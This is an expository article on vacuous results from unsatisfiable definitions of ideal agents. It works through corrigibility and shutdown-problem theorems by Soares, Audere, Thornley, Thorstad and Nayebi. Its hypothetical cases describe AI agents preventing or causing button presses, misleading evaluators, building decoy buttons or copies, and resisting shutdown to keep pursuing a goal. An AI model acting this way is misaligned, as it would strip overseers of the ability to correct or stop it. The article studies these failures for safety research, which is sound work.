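# Vacuous conclusions from unsatisfiable definitions of ideal AI agents

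## When a claim about an ideal agent is vacuous

Much of the theory of artificial intelligence concerns agents that nobody has built. A researcher writes down a list of conditions, for instance that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected reward, or that it always shuts down on request, and then proves something about every agent that meets the list. The subject of such a proof is an *ideal agent*: the researcher has specified it by the conditions it must meet, not by a program that meets them. Call the list D, and suppose that no agent can meet it. Then both of these sentences are true:

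- Every agent that meets D is safe.
- Every agent that meets D is unsafe.

The first and second sentences have equally valid proofs, and neither proof shows anything about safety, though a reader who sees only the first may be reassured. Each sentence is a *vacuous result*, meaning a statement about every agent of a kind that is true only because no agents of that kind exist. Ruling this out requires showing that D is *satisfiable*, meaning that at least one object in the stated class meets it.

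### Why both sentences are true

Logicians read "every agent that meets D is safe" to mean that, for each agent, if it meets D, then it is safe. This "if … then" is the material conditional, whose truth depends only on whether each of its two parts is true.

| The agent meets D | The agent is safe | If the agent meets D, then it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
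| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The conditional is false only in the second row, so an agent in that row is a counterexample. We can see why it is true in the bottom two rows by considering an ordinary truth such as "every number above 5 is above 3". This should hold for all numbers, so "if n is above 5, then n is above 3" must be true for 7, 4 and 2, which fall in the first, third and fourth rows.

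The claim "every agent that meets D is safe" is false only if some agent meets D and is unsafe. If no agent meets D, the claim has no counterexample, so it is true. "Every agent that meets D is unsafe" is then true for the same reason. A proof of both claims is a proof that no agent meets D, because any agent that did would be both safe and unsafe.

In everyday speech, however, most English speakers take "every S is P" to require that there are some S's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997). Logicians call this requirement *existential import*. Readers of Aristotle have usually found it in his logic too, where "all A are B" implies "some A is B" and so implies that an A exists. Corkum's example in *Empty Negations and Existential Import in Aristotle* is "All humans are mortal", which on this reading is true only if there is at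 least one human. Not everyone accepts that Aristotle held this view. Yi (2025) points out in *Did Aristotle have a Doctrine of Existential Import?* that Aristotle thought a valid syllogism could prove a statement about the goat-stag, a creature he knew did not exist.

When nothing meets D, the reading named after Aristotle, whether or not he held it, makes both sentences about D false, while the modern reading makes both true. By the same modern rule, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* counts "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" as both true. Modern logicians gave up existential import partly for convenience. Scientists often want to generalize before they know whether there are any instances, and some general claims help keep their subject class empty. Pima Open's *Module 3*, a chapter of a logic textbook, gives a claim about deserters as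 an example of the latter.

To make the stronger claim, one can state both that every agent that meets D is safe and that some agent meets D. In modern logic, proving the first claim does not prove the second. The second needs an *existence proof*, which either constructs an object that meets the definition or uses a theorem that guarantees one exists. A particular object shown to meet the definition is called a *witness*.

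### Agents, policies and programs

Whether anything meets D depends on what counts as an agent. In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that receives observations and takes actions. A thermostat qualifies because it observes a temperature and switches the heating on or off. The environment is the rest of the world, as far as it affects the agent. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines an environment as a set of states, a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that determines what the agent observes in each state. Most definitions of ideal agents also name an *environment class*, the set of possible worlds in which the agent must perform.

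A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, after each history of actions and observations. Russell and Subramanian call a policy that involves no chance an "agent function", and they insist that it is entirely abstract and separate from any program that produces it. A policy is like an infinite table with a row for every possible history. Mathematically, the rows can be filled in any way, even if no finite recipe could generate them.

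A policy that has a recipe is a *computable function*, meaning that some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. Most policies have no such program, because programs are finite texts that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while no such numbering covers all possible policies. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether that program would ever stop on that input. So the policy "press the button exactly when the observation is the text of a program that eventually stops" is well defined, but no program follows it.

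### Four ways for an agent not to exist

The most basic failure is a contradictory definition, such as one that requires an agent to press the button after every observation and also never to press it. No agent can meet both conditions, whatever its class or hardware.

In other cases the conditions are compatible, but no member of the stated class meets them. Suppose an ideal policy for repeated rock-paper-scissors, with a point for a win and a point off for a loss, must have an expected score of at least zero against every opponent, including one who knows the policy. No deterministic policy meets this condition, because an opponent who knows the next move can beat it every time. If the class also includes randomized policies, the one that picks each move with probability one third meets it. Whether the problem lies in the class or the definition depends partly on wording, since moving the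 word "deterministic" from the description of the class into the definition makes the definition contradictory. But a reader who checks only the listed conditions for a contradiction will miss the problem if "deterministic" is in the description of the class, which may appear only once, many pages earlier.

Then there are definitions that some policy meets and no computable policy does. The button-pressing policy built on the halting problem is one.

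The last obstacle is computation time. Russell and Subramanian consider tournament chess against human grandmasters, played on an ordinary personal computer. A perfectly rational agent would act at every instant to maximize its expected points. In principle, a program can find the best move by searching the game to its end, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on the clock. They therefore distinguish computable functions, whose output some program *eventually* returns, from feasible ones, whose output a given machine delivers when it is due. They conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. For chess, they argue this from the time that deliberation takes but do not prove it.

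The definition of a *bounded-optimal* agent guarantees that such an agent exists. The agent runs the best program that its machine can hold. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the highest expected score, although nobody knows which program that is for chess. This guarantee depends on the number of programs being finite. An agent that may name any positive whole number n, and scores 1 − 1/n for it, has no best policy, because n + 1 always scores higher. A definition that requires an agent to be optimal can be empty for this reason alone.

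Policies that we have enough compute to run are a subset of computable policies, which are a subset of all policies. A proof that some policy in a class meets a definition D therefore also holds for every larger class that contains it, and a proof that no policy in a class meets D also holds for every smaller class inside it. A theorem of the form "every policy that meets D is safe" also stays true when we move to a smaller class, but it is vacuous if no policy in that class meets D.

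The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar scale that medieval logicians drew up for empty terms. Some terms, such as "roses in winter", are empty only for now. "Void" was naturally impossible under Aristotle's physics, but not contradictory. "Chimera", which for them meant a compound of incompatible natures, was empty in the strongest way. An agent that merely needs too much computation is closest to the roses, because a faster machine may one day run it, but no gain in speed would help with an incomputable agent.

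### One theorem, two classes of policy

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) works through a case from the theory of prediction in which the same theorem has content for one class of predictors and none for the other. A predictor is a policy whose actions are forecasts. It watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new bit, gives a probability to each possible value. Let D be the condition that, on every computable sequence, the probability the predictor gives to the bit that actually comes next approaches 1. The theorem is that every predictor that meets D will, from some point on, give a probability above 90% to each next binary digit of π, since a program can generate those digits.

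Among all mathematical predictors this has content, because there is a witness. A computable probability measure is a computable rule that assigns to each finite string the probability that the sequence begins with it. There are only countably many programs, so in the mathematical sense there is a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all such measures. Give each a positive weight w(i), with weights that sum to at most 1, and mix them:

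ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

The predictor's probability for bit b after string x is ξ(xb)/ξ(x).

If the true sequence is computable, some measure on the list, say μₖ, puts all its probability on that sequence, so ξ never falls below w(k) along it. The value of ξ on the first t bits is its starting value, at most 1, multiplied by the probability the predictor gave to each actual bit. A product of factors no larger than 1 can stay above a fixed positive number forever only if the factors approach 1, which is condition D. Sterkenburg also bounds how much worse the mixture can do than any computable predictor. If each forecast is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual bit, the mixture's total exceeds the other predictor's by at most −log w(k), where w(k) is now the weight of that predictor's measure. For a weight of 1/1024, the bound is 10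 bits, however long the sequence runs.

No computable predictor satisfies D. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which p, having seen the bits so far, gives a probability of at most one half. (If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, "at most 0.6" is enough.) The sequence is computable because p is, and p fails D on it because p never gives the next bit a probability near 1.

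The theorem about π remains true for computable predictors, with the same proof. But it is also true that every computable predictor that meets D always gives the digits of π a probability below 10%. The mixture is not a counterexample because no program can produce the list it relies on. To do so, a program would have to exclude every program that runs forever on some input. AIXI, an ideal reinforcement-learning agent, relies on a closely related mixture.

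The impossibility appears only when one predictor must handle the whole environment class. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* notes that every computable sequence, taken alone, has a computable predictor, and that even the predictor that always answers 0 succeeds on any sequence that is eventually all 0s. More computing power does not remove the impossibility. According to Sterkenburg, the same construction works against predictors that can consult the answers to the halting problem, provided that the environment class grows to match.

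### Faults that resemble vacuity

Critics of formal work on agents sometimes call a theorem vacuous when they have a different objection, which needs a different reply. A theorem about ideal agents is vacuous if no agent in the class it considers meets its definition of ideal, and the only repair is then to change the definition's conditions or the class. An example of an agent in the class that meets the definition is a complete answer to the charge.

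The opposite fault is a definition that every agent meets. Suppose a theorem covers "every agent that maximizes some utility function", where a utility function is any assignment of numbers to histories of the world. Any deterministic policy in a given environment, even one that does nothing, maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the history it produces there and 0 to every other history. Proving that some agent meets the definition therefore doesn't show that the definition excludes anything. For that, the author needs an agent that *fails* it. If there is none, the condition adds nothing to the proof, and the theorem is a claim about all agents, which can still be important.

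A theorem can also rest on an assumption that holds in some possible cases but not in the real one. The ideal gas of physics and the perfectly rational traders in economists' theorems about markets are examples. Herbert Simon objected to the assumption of perfect rationality because real firms and people have limited time to think. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of delay reduces utility by the same amount, the best program is the single decision procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay. They concede that no such situation strictly exists, because utilities have a finite range and so an agent cannot keep losing the same amount forever. They defend the assumption as a good approximation over short times and small losses.

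That theorem is not vacuous as stated. Its utility function may take any real value, so it is mathematically possible for utility to fall by a fixed amount per second, and the theorem describes such cases correctly. It would become vacuous if the definition also required utilities to lie between 0 and 1. If utility fell by 0.01 per second, a delay of 101 seconds would lower it by 1.01, which is more than the whole range allows. The remark about finite utilities is therefore an empirical objection to the theorem as stated, but it would refute the version with utilities between 0 and 1.

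"Every model idealizes" is a fair answer to the complaint that an ideal agent is unrealistic, but a poor answer to the complaint that nothing could satisfy its definition. If the ideal case is mathematically possible, we can measure how far the real case is from it and check whether the conclusion still holds. If nothing satisfies the definition, there is no ideal case to measure from. Reasoning about what an impossible agent would do is sometimes still worthwhile, but it needs a different defence.

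### Why the conditions come first

Building an agent before defining it as ideal would show that such an agent can exist, but researchers seldom work in that order. Russell and Subramanian explain that researchers use definitions to guide their work. They choose a desirable property, then look for a design that provably has it, so the choice of property influences the direction of the whole field. Russell and Subramanian also start with what an agent does and leave open how it does it, so a definition need not assume planning, logical reasoning or any other internal mechanism. A theorem about behaviour then applies to many designs, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They trace an older version of the idea to John McCarthy, who held that early research should establish what a system could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. They think he was probably right about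 the early years, but they object that the field later kept perfect rationality as its standard although no real program could meet it.

Safety researchers have a pressing reason to prove results about a powerful agent before building one, since switching it on to see whether it resists shutdown could be dangerous. The philosopher Thornley, who studies how to design agents that reliably shut down, expects a solution to consist of conditions on the agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions lead to the right behaviour, and a way to train agents to satisfy them. On his account, philosophers and decision theorists can supply the conditions and the proof, and machine learning engineers can help with the training. Since this order of work produces an actual agent only at the end, a contradiction among the conditions could go unnoticed during the proof, where every step would still be valid.

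## Finding a contradiction in a definition, and choosing which condition to drop

The first step in finding such a contradiction is to write each condition on its own line, with its quantifiers. For example, "The agent leaves its off switch alone" might become "in every environment in the class, after every history, the agent takes no action that changes the chance of shutdown". The next step is to look for a small decision problem, with perhaps two to four actions, in which the conditions together rule out every action. The problem can be artificial as long as it belongs to the environment class, because the conditions apply to every environment in that class.

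Many conditions have the form "if actions A and B stand in a certain relation, the agent prefers A to B". We can draw an arrow from B to A whenever a condition forces such a preference. If the arrows form a closed loop, the agent prefers some alternative to every action in the loop. If these are the only actions available, an agent that never passes over a preferred alternative cannot choose any of them. Failing to find a loop proves little, because one may exist in a decision problem nobody has considered. To show that the conditions are compatible, we need a witness, meaning an example of an agent that satisfies all of them.

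### Five desiderata for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with a button that tells it to shut down. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function U, which its programmers put together from two others. U<sub>N</sub> is their first attempt to describe their goals, possibly with mistakes, and U<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues want a U that meets at least five desiderata:

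1. *Obedience*: the agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. *No preventing*: it has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. *No causing*: it has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. *Obedient successors*: it has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. *Task pursuit*: otherwise, it maximizes U<sub>N</sub>.

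They knew of no U that meets all five, but they did not prove that none exists.

The word "otherwise" in the last desideratum doesn't specify which situations it covers. If it means that the agent always acts exactly as a pure U<sub>N</sub>-maximizer would until someone presses the button, then a problem with two actions produces a contradiction. Suppose the agent is about to write software for the heavy machinery on a building site. One version safely halts the machines when someone presses the button. The other ignores the button but takes slightly less time to write, so it scores slightly higher on U<sub>N</sub>. Task pursuit requires the quicker version, but the desideratum of obedient successors forbids it.

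The contradiction disappears if "otherwise" means "among the actions that the other desiderata allow". But then the definition must specify how many resources the agent should devote to keeping its machines obedient. Soares and colleagues warn against requiring obedience "at all costs", since an agent could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

The order of quantifiers matters for the desiderata against preventing and causing a button press. The simplest U equals U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and a constant c if someone presses it and the agent shuts down. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its task and believes there is a 50% chance of a press. It can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but doing either reduces its expected utility from the task to 9.

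- Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5c.
- Lowering the chance is worth 8.1 + 0.1c.
- Raising the chance is worth 0.9 + 0.9c.

The agent lowers the chance of a press if c is below 7.75, raises it if c is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone in between. Soares and colleagues prove that, for any costly manipulation of this kind, preventing a press is worthwhile if c is low enough, and causing one is worthwhile if c is high enough. Although each problem has a suitable c, no single value works for all of them. For example, if the agent's task earnings rise to 100 and manipulation still costs 1, then with c = 10, lowering the chance of a press is worth 90.1 and leaving the button alone is worth only 55.

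*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action a, the agent receives U<sub>S</sub> plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press, a]

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so the total value of an action is E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a]. The agent obeys the button and would not give up any of that value to change the chance of a press.

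Even so, this agent does not show that the five desiderata can be met together. It acts as if the button will never be pressed, so it chooses the disobedient machinery, however small the saving and however badly the choice scores on U<sub>S</sub>. Soares and colleagues also describe a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 to the agent. Building an arm that presses the button after tails is worth 10, because the coin has then come up heads in every case where the button isn't pressed. The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown after bad news. If someone else had built an arm that presses the button after heads, the agent would want to remove it.

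### Audere's circle of preferences

These failures might only show that utility indifference is the wrong technique. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that any technique faces part of the same difficulty. Let P be an event, such as a press of the button, that we want the agent to be indifferent to, and let U now be the utility function that describes its task. The proof uses two conditions:

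- *Weak indifference*: for any actions A and B, if E(U | A, P) > E(U | B, P) and E(U | A, not P) > E(U | B, not P), the agent prefers A to B.
- *Sane pure bets*: for any actions A and B, if P is equally likely under both and E(U | A) > E(U | B), the agent prefers A to B.

Under weak indifference, the agent never gives up anything to change the chance of P. Under sane pure bets, it chooses the option with higher expected utility whenever its choice doesn't affect the chance of P. Audere treats weak indifference as following from the desiderata against preventing and causing a press, and sane pure bets as following from task pursuit.

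In the decision problem, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent should profit by betting on the outcome while remaining indifferent to who wins. It sends a courier to deliver a bet to one of the countries. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits will probably surrender. Each action is labeled with two initials, one for the destination and one for the country the agent bets on.

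| Action | Chance that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The conditions force four preferences:

- NS over NN, by sane pure bets. Northland's chance is 0.1 under both, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
- SS over NS, by weak indifference. SS pays more if Northland wins (0 against −0.1) and more if Southland wins (1 against 0.9).
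- SN over SS, by sane pure bets. Northland's chance is 0.9 under both, and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
- NN over SN, by weak indifference. NN pays more if Northland wins (1 against 0.9) and more if Southland wins (0 against −0.1).

The agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. Whichever action it takes, it prefers another. Choosing at random does not help, since any random choice gives some probability to an action the agent should never take.

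The contradiction requires Audere's two conditions, sane pure bets and weak indifference, and a third condition, that the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. Any two of the three are compatible in this problem, so dropping any one is a possible repair. An agent that ranks actions by expected utility has noncircular preferences and meets sane pure bets. An agent that ignores the probabilities and averages the two payoffs scores the actions 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, in the order of the table. It has noncircular preferences and meets weak indifference. An agent with circular preferences can meet both of Audere's conditions as long as it never faces more than two of the actions at once.

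A reader's comment below Audere's post applies the story to AI. Northland's victory stands for no shutdown, and visiting Northland stands for behavior that looks dangerous and will probably lead evaluators to shut the agent down. A bet on Northland is an investment in factories and laboratories that pays only if the agent keeps running. A bet on Southland is cautious work that can be stopped at any time without loss. An agent with utility indifference considers only the payoffs if it isn't shut down, so it chooses NN. It alarms its evaluators and still invests in factories, for an expected utility of 0.1 when it could have had 0.8.

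Audere's own example of the same fault is a sealed bet on whether anyone will press the button. The bet has no influence on whether someone does. It creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. An agent with utility indifference whose task is to maximize paperclips accepts the bet, even if a press is very likely.

The proof covers every utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes. If U is constant, neither condition ever applies, so every agent meets both. The contradiction also arises only if the environment class includes a case like the courier's, where an available action changes the chance of P. Without such a case, an action that yields more utility whether or not P holds also has the higher expected utility, so an ordinary expected-utility maximizer meets both conditions.

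Replacing weak indifference with a more modest condition doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose we require only that the agent be indifferent between two actions with equal expected utility given P and equal expected utility given not P. Take any A with higher expected utility than B both given P and given not P, and let C be an action with A's expected utilities in those two cases and B's chance of P. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets, and is indifferent between A and C by the modest condition. If preference carries over between actions between which the agent is indifferent, it prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

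Some readers of the post objected to the conditions themselves. One imagined an AI tasked with raising human intelligence. It can run careful trials, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also rewrites people's values so that nobody ever wants to shut it down. The chance of the shutdown button being pressed is close to zero either way, so sane pure bets requires the AI to release the virus. The condition takes into account how likely a press is, but not how the agent made it so. Another reader thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down whenever its users want it to, rather than be indifferent. Someone replied that such an agent would also have a reason to influence what its users want, for instance by appearing more helpful than it is.

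### Small tolerances do not break the circle

We don't expect a real agent to have exact preferences, so we might hope that the contradiction depends on tiny differences in utility. To test this, we can apply each condition only when the utility differences it compares are larger than a tolerance d. The calculation below extends Audere's table and is not part of the original proof. Here m is the courier's fee, and p is the probability that the country he visits wins.

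| Action | Chance that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | p | 1 | 0 | p |
| NS | p | −m | 1 − m | 1 − p − m |
| SS | 1 − p | 0 | 1 | p |
| SN | 1 − p | 1 − m | −m | 1 − p − m |

In both uses of weak indifference, the preferred action yields exactly m more in each case. In both uses of sane pure bets, its expected utility is higher by 1 − 2p − m. The circle therefore remains whenever d is less than both m and 1 − 2p − m.

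With Audere's numbers, m = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the contradiction remains for any tolerance below 0.1. Raising the fee to 0.4 makes both gaps equal to 0.4, so the contradiction remains for any tolerance below 0.4. The payoffs then run from −0.4 to 1, a range of 1.4, so the agent could ignore differences of more than a quarter of that range and still have no acceptable action.

For a given p, the best fee for keeping the circle is ½ − p, which allows any tolerance below that amount. As p shrinks, this bound approaches one third of the range of payoffs but never reaches it. A tolerance of a third of the range would therefore break this particular circle, but the agent would then not reliably care about a third of what it could gain or lose. A tolerance fixed in advance, say 5 units of utility, fails because multiplying all the payoffs by 100 makes the gaps 40. Allowing approximate agents doesn't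 remove the contradiction, so one of the conditions has to change.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) starts from an agent's preferences and does not assume that it maximizes a utility function. This brings more conditions into view, and so more candidates for dropping. Thornley considers a moment at which an agent has three actions, Prevent, Leave and Cause, which affect only the chance that someone presses the button at the next step. The agent compares *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to complete courses of events. The First Theorem has six conditions:

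- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the attempt to influence the button does not matter to the agent in itself.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two prospects to which the agent is indifferent leaves it indifferent.
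- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will choose Prevent if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what follows a press. The three actions amount to different mixtures of these two prospects, and the agent picks the mixture with the most of the one it prefers.

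An expected-utility maximizer that cares only about results, and not about whether it tried to influence the button, meets all six conditions, so the theorem is not vacuous. To get a contradiction, we have to add that the agent never chooses Prevent or Cause, and that at some moment when it has those options, it has a preference about whether the button is pressed.

The Second Theorem shows why useful agents will often have such preferences. It adds *Completeness*, the condition that for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. When the shutdown time is the same, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it were indifferent between an early shutdown with 3 facts and a late one with 2, it would have to prefer an early shutdown with 4 facts to the late one with 2. By the same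 reasoning, it can be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. Of the 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome, the agent is therefore indifferent in at most 6 and has a preference in at least 30.

The Third Theorem concerns what an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today, and does not care whether shutdown comes immediately or after an extra day without discoveries. Then it prefers discovering nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 facts today and shutting down. It will therefore give up resources it could have used to discover 50 facts to stay on, and more patient agents will give up more.

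Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate each condition, and whether the violation would keep the agent from manipulating the button. For none of the conditions is the answer to both questions clearly yes. An agent that violates Backward Induction does not think even one step ahead, and one that violates Better Chances can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Training an agent to violate Transitivity may be feasible, but it is hard to see how that would help. An impatient agent will give up less to manipulate the button, but it is also less useful.

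The natural choice seems to be training the agent to dislike manipulation, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley worries that we could not verify that the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead us, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Even a general aversion to manipulation might not stop the agent when it sees an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

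Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that many agents would violate this condition without any special training. If a person asks the agent to shut down before it acts, the request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. And if the agent cares about what people want, ignoring the request matters to it even when everything else turns out the same. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He replies to Thornley that training against each kind of manipulation is necessary only if the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe and to resist requests to stop.

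An example from Soares and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on this. An agent aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what produces it. Its programmers expect to be able to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. Instead, the agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resists shutdown so that it can keep drugging people. A request to stop helps only if the agent's goal gives the request the right weight.

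In 2024, Thornley mentioned that work on violating Completeness was in progress. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a *preferential gap* between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one makes the agent prefer it, but a preferential gap can remain after a slight improvement. The fact-finding agent can therefore lack a preference in all 36 pairs of early and late shutdowns and still always prefer finding more facts when runs are equally long.

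The following rule shows that such preferences are possible. The agent compares two lotteries only if they give shutdown the same probability at every step, and it then prefers the one with more expected facts. These preferences are transitive and satisfy Better Chances. The agent has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause, since each gives shutdown a different probability. In Audere's problem, if Northland's victory counts as no shutdown, the agent prefers NS to NN and SN to SS, and has no other preferences among the four actions. It therefore satisfies sane pure bets and violates weak indifference, and its preferences don't form a circle.

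But an agent with no preference among three actions may take any of them, including a costly attempt at Prevent. It also needs a rule for choosing. Thorstad describes an answer from Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's work. They train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length and to choose at random between lengths. They measure the randomness as *Neutrality*, where L is the length and π the agent's policy:

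Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l | π) log₂ Pr(L = l | π)

With two possible lengths, this reaches its maximum of 1 when each has probability one half. *Usefulness* is the expected number of coins the agent collects in a run of a given length, as a fraction of the highest expected number possible for that length. This fraction is then averaged over the lengths the agent brings about.

Cullen and colleagues' trained agents score close to the maximum on both measures in gridworlds, small simulated mazes with coins, so they are approximate witnesses within that class of environments. Pressing a button in these mazes makes the run longer. Neutrality is evidence that an agent does not favour long runs, but a neutral agent still presses the button about half the time when there are two possible lengths.

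Thorstad's main criticism is how much neutral agents give up. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers N. An agent that maximizes coins always chooses the long run and collects N. A neutral agent collects (N + 1)/2 on average, but its Usefulness is perfect. Thorstad notes that the loss has no upper limit. This is correct in coins, but with two lengths the loss is always less than half of N. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. Their agents violate Completeness by design, but they also give up part of task pursuit.

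*The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper on the governance of AI agents, concludes from this research that "a stop cannot be assured from inside the agent". This is stronger than what the theorems show, which is that an agent cannot meet certain sets of conditions together. An agent that violates one of the conditions may still be possible. The paper recommends limiting what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and adding external safeguards that work without its cooperation. This advice is sensible even if only the weaker conclusion holds, since nobody yet knows how to train a powerful agent to violate the right condition.

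### Agents that want to shut down

Another way to remove the contradiction is to drop the condition that the agent must not cause its off button to be pressed. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents whose goal is to shut down. If such an agent escapes human control and can reach its off button, it presses the button and does no further harm, so it acts as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. *The Law of Stop* describes a similar proposal by Conitzer.

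Such an agent exists, since a program that switches itself off immediately is one. That example is trivial, so the designers must also keep the button out of the agent's reach while it does something useful. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that an agent that cannot reach its button may deliberately do harm so that people will press it. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks. Thorstad leaves out the same condition for a different reason, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

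### Putting obedience before the task

A designer can also keep all five desiderata but rank them, so that no gain on the task outweighs a loss of safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses shutdown with non-Archimedean utilities, in which no quantity of a lesser good adds up to one unit of a greater good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) uses ordinary numbers as weights, with large gaps between them, and claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in a model called the off-switch game.

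In one round of the game, an assistant can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the assistant off. Neither side sees the full state of the world. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing whether the off switch can be expected to work, compared with doing nothing.
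3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty of at most 1 for changing the expected value of a set of other goals, again compared with doing nothing.
5. Task: a number between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease, and they must satisfy three further conditions, in which c is a negative number that in effect sets the smallest caution penalty that counts:

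- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

These conditions are compatible, since the weights 200, 150, 101, 100 and 1 meet them all when B = 1 and c = −0.1. Nayebi's theorem is that every optimal policy then waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, sends only true messages, has a caution penalty of zero and, within those limits, does as well as possible on the task. If there are finitely many moves and messages, some policy must have the highest score, so the theorem applies to at least one policy.

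Nayebi also proves that no agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five desiderata across a certain class of environments. The weighted sum is also a single number, so having five scores does not explain why the assistant avoids this result. The proof assumes, among other things, that tampering with the reward yields more than twice the best ordinary reward and that catastrophes have positive reward. A sum dominated by safety scores need not satisfy these assumptions.

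Several of the desiderata hold because of how Nayebi sets up the game. Once the assistant waits, the person's decision to switch it off takes effect immediately under the game's rules, so the assistant has no chance to disobey. A silent assistant gets the full score for truthfulness, since "all its messages are true" holds when it sends none. The caution penalty can be zero only if the game offers some way to avoid it, and an approved task that changes the world may not offer one. The single-round theorem leaves out the desideratum of obedient successors. In the version with many rounds, any agent the assistant creates inherits its values by definition.

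In Audere's terms, this assistant drops weak indifference. Its caution score can include a penalty for any change in the chance of shutdown, so it will sacrifice task reward to keep that chance the same as if it had done nothing. The penalty applies even to good work, if that work makes people less inclined to switch the assistant off. The assistant satisfies task pursuit only in the weaker sense, among the actions that the other scores allow.

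Soares and colleagues objected to designs of this type a decade earlier. They argued that an agent penalized for deception still has a reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. They wanted an agent that never has that reason. Nayebi answers that the caution score blocks a true but misleading statement if it would lead to something irreversible. The score does this only if the chosen set of goals registers the harm.

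Nayebi also gives bounds for an assistant that has learned its scores imperfectly. For one round, the probability that it acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or incurs a caution penalty is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

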